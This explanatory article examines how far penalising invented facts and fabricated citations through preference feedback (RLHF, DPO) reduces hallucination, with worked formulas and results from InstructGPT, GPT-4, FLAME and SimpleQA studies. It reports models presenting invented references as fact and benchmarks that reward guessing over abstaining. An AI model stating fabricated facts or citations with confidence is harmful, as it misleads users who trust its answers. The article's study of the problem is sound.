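# Penalising fabricated citations and factual errors through preference feedback: how far it reduces hallucination in language models

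## What happens when a rater marks an answer down for an invented fact?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, picking each by probabilities it computes from the text so far. Chatbots tend to answer in the same fluent, assured tone whether or not they are right. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the paper's researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

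One way to reduce hallucination is to have people compare a model's answers and mark down the ones with invented facts, then train the model on their choices. These people are called raters (or labelers, annotators or crowdworkers), and their judgements are called preference feedback. A rater's verdict reaches the model through a couple of formulas and a good deal of averaging, and some of the method's limits are already visible in those steps.

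### Hallucinations and fabricated citations

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when the user tells the model to use only a given text and the model adds details that the text does not contain, as when a summary includes something that was not in the article. A rater needs only the text and the answer to check for this error. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, with no particular source text to check it against. To address these, OpenAI had to gather real answers already flagged as untrue, review them, and, where it could, build a set of correct facts for comparison.

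A fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a work, court case or web page that does not exist, is usually an open-domain error. In related errors, a model cites a real work for something it does not say, which is a misattributed citation, or gets a real work's year or authors wrong. *MuninAI* (2026) credits CiteTracer, a framework for classifying citation errors, with separating whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. A rater who checks only that the source exists can miss a misattributed citation.

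Fabricated citations are correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones unless someone looks them up, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), they always paired a real journal name with an article title that did not exist. People often don't look references up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases that they believed were real. In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references across 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Among the worst single papers is one on urinary-diversion surgery, described in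 *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

Suppose a user asks for a paper showing that afternoon naps improve memory in older adults. In answer A, the model cites a paper that doesn't exist, giving authors, a year, a plausible title and the name of a real journal. In answer B, the model says it cannot recall a specific paper and suggests search terms for PubMed, a database of medical literature. Answer B is an abstention, meaning that the model leaves the citation out instead of guessing. A rater searches for the paper cited in answer A, can't find it, and prefers answer B.

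### From a preference to a reward

The standard way to use that judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next, they collect preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that raters would give a new answer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of four answers gives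 six pairs like A and B, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

A preference is not yet a number that a model can maximise. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies one. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the scores fix how often raters will choose one answer over another:

share preferring B = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Solving for the scores gives

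r(B) − r(A) = ln(share / (1 − share))

If 80% of raters prefer B, the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. An even split would give a gap of zero, and 99% agreement would give a gap of about 4.6. Only the gap matters, because adding ten points to both rewards would not change the predicted share of raters who prefer B.

Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If four out of five choices go to answer B, the best fit predicts an 80% chance of B being chosen. Usually only a few raters see any one pair, so the reward model in effect estimates this share by pooling similar pairs. To do this, it has to learn which features of the text tend to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

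A figure of 80% is plausible. If raters split 80 to 20 on every pair of answers, two raters picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Some of the dissent may come from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors labelling training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. Under the first instructions, a rater who had some doubt about A's reference might still have picked A for giving the user what they had asked for.

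### From a reward to a change in behaviour

The last step trains the policy, which is the usual name for the model that answers users. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from where it began. Write P₀(y) for the probability that it gave answer y at the start, and P(y) for the probability after training. Developers then look for the P that maximises

average reward − β × KL(P, P₀)

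KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions diverge, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on answers of the kind it learned from, and because an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

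This problem has an exact solution. With a little algebra the quantity above turns into a constant minus β times the divergence between P and one particular distribution, and because a divergence is never below zero, the best P is that distribution itself:

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Divide the formula for B by the formula for A and it cancels:

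P(B)/P(A) = P₀(B)/P₀(A) × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

So training multiplies the odds of B by exp(gap/β). Let β be 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising posts. With a gap of 1.39 the odds rise by a factor of exp(1.39/0.5), which is 4², or 16. If the policy gave B 20% of the time before training and A the other 80%, leaving aside all other answers, the odds of B were 1 to 4. They become 16 to 4, and B now makes up 80% of answers. (That this equals the 80% of raters is an accident of the numbers chosen.)

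The result is very sensitive to β. At β = 1, the odds of B over A rise only fourfold, and B reaches half of all answers. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the factor is 4¹⁰, about a million, and A almost disappears even though a fifth of the raters preferred it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that even a small reward gap can shift a great deal of probability, so an error that looks minor in the reward model may be much larger in the policy. The formula also depends only on which answer raters prefer, whether or not that answer is accurate. If 80% of them had believed the invented reference and preferred A, the factor of 16 would have favoured A.

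These figures describe the optimum. A real training run uses an imperfect reward model and stops short of that optimum, so the figures are more useful as a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect than as a forecast.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes training of this type as reweighting answers that the starting model already gives, without adding any that it rules out. If the starting model abstained once in a thousand times, a 16-fold rise in the odds would bring the rate to only 1.6%. This is a large part of why the starting point matters so much, and it gives supervised fine-tuning, where the model can see examples of abstention, a larger role than the three-step outline suggests.

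Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets to the same optimum by running the solution backwards. Rearranged, it reads

r(y) = β ln(P(y)/P₀(y)) + β ln Z

which means that any policy already carries an implied score for every answer: how far training has raised that answer's probability, times β, plus a constant. Rafailov and colleagues put these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The constant cancels again, leaving

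share preferring B = σ(β ln(P(B)/P₀(B)) − β ln(P(A)/P₀(A)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Everything on the right comes from the policy and its starting point, so developers can train the policy directly until its predicted shares fit the recorded choices. For the nap question the expression inside σ has to equal 1.39, and with β at 0.5 that again requires the odds of B to have risen 16-fold. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it does so more strongly when the implied scores have the pair in the wrong order.

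### One score for a whole answer

All these formulas treat an answer as a single object, y, with no separate term for the citation. A realistic answer A might run to 300 words, with a decent explanation of how sleep affects memory and one invented reference near the end. One rater prefers B because A's reference is invented, another prefers B because it is short, and a third prefers A because it is thorough. The gap of 1.39 is the net effect of all these reasons. It would be about the same if the reference lowered A's score by 2 points and the explanation raised it by 0.6, or if the reference lowered it by 1.4 and nothing else had any effect.

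In principle, a large enough set of comparisons can separate these effects, provided invented references appear in both long and short answers, and in both friendly and curt ones. In practice, the other qualities also strongly influence which answer raters prefer. Lambert describes the preference stage of training as largely a matter of style. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it attributed the chatbot's wordiness partly to trainers who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". Ouyang and colleagues had raters record hallucination in a separate yes/no box, alongside an overall score from 1 to 7, but they trained their reward model only on the rankings.

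*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers in two sentences, first claiming falsely that water takes longer to boil there and then stating correctly that it boils at a lower temperature. Ordinary preference training gives the whole answer a single reward of −0.35, placed on the final token, which penalises the true sentence along with the false one. Scoring each sentence separately for factuality would give the false one −0.5 and the true one +0.5.

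The false part of an answer can be very small. In a pilot study on financial questions that a model had to answer from supplied documents, *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up on average 2.77% of an answer. The study worked with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores. It gives every token in an answer the same credit or blame, so if a wrong percentage brings the score below the group's average, training also makes the correct figures around it less likely. The 2.77% figure comes from one model on one closed-domain task, and an invented reference would take up a much larger part of a short answer like A. Misplaced blame also doesn't cancel the penalty. True sentences also occur in answers that score well, so some of their blame should average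 out over many examples, while an invention that raters reliably catch continues to be penalised. But a single score for the whole answer makes the training signal weaker and noisier, and leaves room for a model to avoid blame by saying less.

### OpenAI's diagnosis in 2022

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among the model's limitations and gave three reasons why the problem was hard to fix. All three reasons apply to the nap question.

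The first difficulty given was that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth". Raters don't take part in this stage. The policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them, but nobody looks up the references. The reward model has only the text of the answer and what it learned from past rankings, and the reference in answer A looks like a good one.

OpenAI's second reason was that a model trained to be more cautious declines questions it can answer correctly. Rewarding B on the question about naps also makes the model more likely to abstain on questions where it could have named a real paper.

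The third concerned supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI says misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the example answer reflects what its human writer knows. If someone writing an example answer to the nap question knows a real paper and cites it, a model that has no trace of that paper learns to produce a citation anyway, as in A. If the writer knows of no paper and writes B, a model that could have cited the real one learns to withhold it. The writer can't tell which model will be trained on the example. Preference training then starts from the fine-tuned model, and β penalises the policy for moving away from it.

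## Why would a penalty make a model stop inventing things?

Penalising invented references could teach a model which papers exist, or it could teach the model to hold back when its knowledge is weak. Most of the benefit comes from holding back, and the penalty teaches the model few new facts. The explanation starts with how models come to invent things before raters have read any of their answers.

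### Why base models guess

Predicting text well leads a base model to invent things even when every training document is true. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They started from the Good–Turing estimate, an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a tiny training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays: Ann's four times, Ben's three times, and Carla's, Dev's and Ella's once each. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next statement will be about someone new is 30%.

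A good predictor has to allow for this. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with the same frequency, on average. About 30% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be birthdays it has never seen. Its training data doesn't show which of these dates are right, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so nearly all of that 30% is false. A model that only recited its training data would make no such errors, but it would predict poorly because it would rule out everything new.

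Ten statements are too few for the theorem to have any force. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a later version that allows for questions and abstentions, and its correction terms show how much data the argument needs:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers available for each question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once, then s is 0.2. The second term subtracts about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) must give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements, the third term alone would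 subtract 0.12. The bound is nearly tight, since some calibrated algorithm achieves an error rate of roughly s.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that none can be worked out from the others. The 2024 version also assumes at most one fact per document and a model that writes without a prompt. Real training text does contain errors, which should make hallucination worse. The theorem also assumes calibration, which a developer can choose to give up. For example, OpenAI describes a program that never hallucinates but is very bad at predicting text. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

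So the bound applies to base models, and later training can get below it by raising δ. A penalty raises δ by making the model abstain where an ordinary document would continue. GPT-4 became less calibrated during reinforcement learning, but that measurement came from a multiple-choice exam, which tests a different kind of calibration.

The bound should hardly apply to references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on an institutional web page and in several indexes, so few titles should occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the OpenAI paper, suggests that models may invent them because a neural network stores titles less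 reliably than a database does. If that is right, many invented references appear in place of real papers that were in the training text. This is fairly encouraging for the use of a penalty, because a title that appeared many times in training may leave traces in the model that an invented one lacks.

### Why imitation teaches guessing

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman developed the company's 2022 complaint about human-written example answers into an argument for reinforcement learning. He argued that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to use facts it already holds. If an example asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "sci-fi", a model that holds this fact learns to output facts it has. But an example that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and answers "Solo" teaches a model that lacks this fact to make things up. Schulman expected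 small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to have the same problem, because they hold fewer facts than the model they copy.

Mixing in examples of "I don't know" doesn't fix this. Suppose the writer knows the answers to 80% of the questions and abstains on the rest, while the model has a good grasp of half of them. If the gaps in the writer's knowledge and the model's are unrelated, the model sees abstentions on a fifth of the questions it could answer and on a fifth of those it couldn't. It learns to abstain a fifth of the time, more or less at random. (In practice both will tend to be ignorant of obscure things, which softens the problem without removing it.)

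Now suppose the model generates its own answers and gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If it is right 90% of the time on questions it knows well and 10% of the time on the rest, it gains an average of 0.8 points per answer in the first group and loses 0.8 in the second. Training will push it to answer the first group and abstain on the second, provided that its internal state differs between the two. This matches Schulman's account, in which imitation can teach a model the phrases for expressing doubt and reinforcement learning can teach it when to use them.

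He probably gives reinforcement learning slightly too much credit. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How* (2024) describes ordinary fine-tuning on trivia questions, with the answers to unfamiliar ones replaced by "I don't know". The model then said "I don't know" more often the less familiar a question was. So imitation can also teach a model to say "I don't know" when it should, if somebody first works out what the model knows. Reinforcement learning avoids that step because it rewards the model's own answers, and the mistakes among them show what it doesn't know.

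OpenAI summarises a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues as finding that fine-tuning on new facts first reduces hallucination, then increases it. That would fit a model that first learns to draw on the facts it already has and only later, as it memorises the unfamiliar answers, learns to answer without any basis. The result also suggests that a short training run could make new facts look harmless.

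### When better answers make a worse model

If Schulman is right, training a model to prefer more accurate answers could backfire when the accuracy comes from outside the model. Lin, Gao and colleagues tested this directly in *FLAME* (2024). They had Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, write biographies, using 500 people for training and another 183 for evaluation. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits each one into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The base model wrote much more accurate biographies when it was given retrieved documents. They then trained the model, without documents, on different sets of answers.

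| What the model learned from | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No further training, but with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Imitating its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Imitating the retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preferring its own more factual biographies to its less factual ones (DPO) | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
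| Preferring retrieval-backed biographies to its own (DPO) | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In the last row, every preferred answer came from the more accurate source, yet the trained model made about 11 more false claims per biography than the one that had only imitated those same retrieval-backed answers, and slightly fewer true ones. It had learned to write in the detail that retrieved documents make possible, but it had no documents to draw on. Building the preference pairs from the model's own biographies worked better, though the gain over the base model was only 2.5 points, and the same checker picked the training pairs and scored the final results.

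Lin and colleagues say that unfamiliar information is the likely cause, but their design can't quite establish this. In the retrieval condition, all the preferred answers came from one source and all the rejected ones from another, so DPO may have picked up any difference in style between the two, such as a higher density of names and dates. Either explanation is a reason to compare answers that the model wrote under the same conditions. Ordinary RLHF does this when raters rank several answers from one model, but not when someone adds an expert's correction and marks it as the winner.

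In their full method, Lin and colleagues applied the lesson to Llama-2 70B and to general instructions. For requests that call for facts, they replaced human-written example answers with the model's own and added preference pairs that compared answers on factuality alone. This raised the FActScore by 5.6 points over their standard training. The model did not become less helpful, as it still won 51.2% of comparisons on following instructions.

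The small gain in true claims is expected, because a right/wrong verdict provides little information about a fact the model doesn't know. Telling a model someone's birthday narrows 365 dates to one, which provides about 8.5 bits. Marking a blind guess as wrong rules out a single date, which provides about 0.004 bits. Averaged over right and wrong guesses, a verdict on a blind guess provides only about 0.03 bits. If the model already gives the date it guesses a 50% chance, the verdict provides a full bit. A penalty can therefore strengthen a model's knowledge of facts it half-knows, but it can do almost nothing to teach facts the model lacks. Most of the facts that users ask about will also never come up in training. The lesson that carries over to new questions is to abstain when knowledge is weak.

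### How likely to be right is likely enough?

How weak that grasp must be before the model abstains depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a perfect rater gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model has a chance p of being right, an answer earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

and this is better than the zero for abstaining when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.75 when λ = 3, and 0.9 when λ = 9. If the model in the earlier example about naps and memory has a candidate reference that is 60% likely to be real, citing it earns 0.2 points on average at λ = 1 and loses 0.6 at λ = 3. A rater who lets some errors through lowers the effective penalty, and therefore the threshold.

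In preference training nobody chooses λ. It falls out of the gaps between the rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer:

λ = (r(abstain) − r(wrong)) / (r(right) − r(abstain))

Suppose raters check every reference perfectly, 80% prefer an abstention to an invented reference, and 95% prefer a real reference to an abstention. The reward gaps are then 1.39 and ln 19 (about 2.94), which makes λ about 0.47 and the threshold 0.32. A model that maximises this reward should offer a citation even when it is nearly twice as likely to be fake as real. The threshold is this low despite perfect checking because raters prefer real references to abstentions more strongly than they prefer abstentions to invented references.

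The gaps also reflect how many raters agree rather than how bad the error is. If nearly all raters think one answer is marginally better, the gap is large. According to The Decoder, Schulman similarly complained that a reward model trained on rankings learns which of two answers is better but gets no good signal of how much better, even though the fine boundary between answering and abstaining depends on the size of that difference.

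With λ = 0, the average score for answering is p, so any guess with some chance of being right beats an abstention. OpenAI's 2025 paper argues that most of the field scores models this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest non-answer may score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations scores 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose their data, their algorithms and the models they release, so a penalty in preference training has to work against a selection process that rewards guessing.

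Kalai and colleagues' test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrates the conflict. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini. Both still score below a model that always abstains, which would get zero.

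### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI proposed stating the penalty in a benchmark's instructions. The instructions would say to answer only if more than, for example, 75% confident, and that a mistake loses 3 points while "I don't know" scores 0. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, the figure used in the 2026 article.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also stated penalties in their instructions.

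The argument for stating the penalty in the question is that different uses call for different thresholds. A hidden penalty of 3 favours a cautious model and a hidden penalty of 0 favours a reckless one, so developers would have to agree on a single number. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting how readily it guesses. OpenAI calls this behavioural calibration.

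The proposal depends on models responding to the stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who looked mainly at accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty.

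Other tests have been much less encouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models about penalties from 1 to 100 on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The models almost never abstained, and their rate of wrong answers barely changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models answered even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice and they had been explicitly told to use their own confidence to decide.

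The wording may explain some of the disagreement. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites work by Zong and colleagues in which models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, and work by Kim and Jung in which an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues phrased their scoring as partial credit for abstaining. However, they also tried the penalty wording on a small scale and saw similar performance, so wording can't explain all of the disagreement. The questions also differed, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, where models have more reason for doubt than in school mathematics.

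Without the safeguard, all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they too answered far more often than they should have. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining ignores how serious an error is.

None of this is strong evidence against penalties applied during training. With a prompt, a finished model has to work out a threshold from a number and act on it, whereas a training penalty changes the model until the threshold is part of its behaviour. Combining the two is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for it and notes that an earlier attempt failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

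### Does the model have anything to go on?

All of this assumes the model has some internal sign of when it is likely to be wrong. Without one, a penalty could only make it abstain more or less often on all questions alike.

The GPT-5-mini figures give some evidence that a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told the model that errors carried no penalty, it answered almost every question. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its earlier answers. The comparison is rough, since the two runs used different instructions, but the model had clearly been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. More than half of its earlier answers were also wrong, so a stricter penalty could still have removed many errors.

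In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for such a signal in references. They asked six models for five paper or book titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as fabricated if an exact search on Bing found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of the GPT-4 titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. The search found that 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were fabricated, compared with between 59.6% and 76.7% for the other models.

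The researchers then asked each model directly, ten times, whether each title it had produced existed, and recorded the share of yeses. They also asked indirectly, by having the model say who wrote the paper in three separate sessions and then judge how far the lists of names overlapped. This method comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. The model should keep giving the same names if the paper is real and appeared often in its training data, but is likely to give different names each time if it made the paper up.

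Both methods worked about equally well for GPT-4. The indirect question reached an AUC of 0.878, meaning a randomly chosen real title scored higher than a randomly chosen fake one about 88% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The best direct question reached 0.887. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for the original ChatGPT model and the largest Llama 2. Neither method was effective for the three weakest models.

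A fake title can pass the test if it is close to a famous one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*, as its authors. Raters probably also find fakes like this the hardest to spot.

Agrawal and colleagues show that a capable 2023 model held information that could separate many of its fake titles from its real ones when it was questioned afterwards in the right way. They don't show that this information was available while the model was writing, or that training could make the model use it then. Their test also can't detect misattributed citations.

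Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before the model responded to each question, the researchers compared how strongly it favoured the likeliest first word of an answer with how strongly it favoured the likeliest first word of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The difference correctly predicted 97.6% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain.

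That margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones (11% for the best model, 41% for the worst). Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. The components that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. When the researchers moderately strengthened the abstaining components, wrongly attempted answers fell by about a third, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to 41.5%. The change in effect moves the threshold for answering without improving the model's judgement, and a crude penalty could do the same.

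In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues improved the judgement itself by training a small classifier on the activity of those components and letting it decide when to abstain. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than decisions based on the model's own margin, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 12.7%. The models therefore contained more information about answerability than they were using. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) have since used internal signals of this kind as the reward, training a model to correct claims when it is uncertain of them.

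This finding may not apply directly to fabricated citations. A question with no answer differs from one about a real paper that the model has only partly memorised, and Nguyen and colleagues expressly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Their classifier also learned from correct labels showing which questions had answers, whereas a model trained on preferences has to learn that distinction from raters' verdicts.

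## How much has human feedback reduced hallucination?

Developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without preference training, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in hallucination since GPT-3 is due to human feedback. In the few published comparisons, models repeat popular misconceptions clearly less often after preference training, but the results for invented details are mixed.

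### InstructGPT's two stages

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, against 41% for GPT-3, its base model. This halving combines the effects of two stages of training, in which InstructGPT first imitated human-written answers and then learned from raters' rankings. People often cite it as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination, but isolating the effect of the rankings requires the figure for a model that only imitated.

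OpenAI gave that figure in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022:

| | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Imitation alone removed about four fifths of the inventions. The model that had also learned from rankings invented things more than twice as often as the one that had only imitated. So commentators who say that RLHF made hallucination worse in InstructGPT are reading the numbers correctly. (The post has 17.2% where the paper has 21%, and OpenAI explains the difference in neither.)

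The rankings may not have caused the whole increase, because the imitation-only model in the table isn't the model from which reinforcement learning started. Ouyang and colleagues trained the imitation-only model on the human-written answers for 16 passes. They trained the starting model for only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in, and kept adding such text during reinforcement learning so that the model wouldn't lose skills like translation. Base models learn to guess from this kind of training, so adding the text may have brought back some of the inventions.

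Answer length could also explain much of the difference. The human-written answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts the contractors wrote themselves, so a model that imitates them probably gives short answers too. If each sentence has a 4% chance of containing an invented detail, 7.8% of two-sentence answers will contain one, as will about 17% of answers between four and five sentences long. The table would therefore look the same if training on the rankings made answers 2.3 times as long without changing the error rate per sentence. In the toxicity tests, the imitation-only model was the least toxic but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or degenerate responses. They don't report answer lengths for the hallucination test, so this explanation remains a guess.

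The raters' instructions probably also mattered. Raters put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness only in the final evaluation, so they were judging the model by a standard it had not been trained on. The same raters might have produced a better result with different instructions.

The hallucination rates come from raters ticking a box, so they leave out any fabrication the raters missed. They also cover only closed-domain tasks, which made up about 12% of the test prompts.

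### Why the score on misconceptions rose

TruthfulQA gives a much more favourable picture of the rankings. It has 817 short questions that invite a popular but wrong answer, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues had trained graders (other models) mark whether each answer was true, and whether it was also informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. They ran the questions with and without an instruction to give that reply unless completely certain. These are the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters:

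| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Imitation only | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF without added pre-training text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

Without the instruction, imitation nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the increase came from uninformative answers. When models trained on rankings gave true answers, those answers were nearly always informative too. This gain is hard to attribute to answer length or more frequent abstention.

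The effect of the instruction to abstain is less consistent. With it, the RLHF model trained without the added text gave about 19 fewer false answers per hundred questions, but also about 16 fewer answers that were both true and informative. InstructGPT, which differs from that model only in the added text, became less truthful with the same instruction. It is hard to see why, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one cell of the table.

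The improvement was smaller in human evaluation than in automatic grading. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gains in human evaluation as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Misconceptions should be close to the best case for preference feedback. GPT-3 had probably read both the myth about coughing and its correction, so training only has to make the correct version more likely, and a rater can often recognise a familiar myth without much research. OpenAI similarly described its method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Obscure references are much harder, because the model may never have stored them properly and the rater has to look them up.

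The gain also depended on the kinds of questions raters had seen. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to having too few training prompts with false premises. They thought that deliberately collecting such prompts could greatly reduce the problem.

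### GPT-4 and comparisons aimed at hallucination

For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI collected preference data specifically to reduce hallucination. OpenAI used two methods. For open-domain errors, it gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, and had people label additional comparisons for the reward models. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 produce the comparisons itself:

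1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 lists the hallucinations in its answer.
3. If it finds any, it rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer. If it finds no hallucinations, the old and new answers become a training pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

An answer and GPT-4's corrected version of it should differ mainly in the invented facts, so the pair provides a much clearer training signal for the reward model than two independently written answers, which also differ in length and tone. However, GPT-4 can only remove the errors it recognises, and any it misses remain in the preferred answer. These pairs are also AI feedback, so the closed-domain result is not due to human raters alone.

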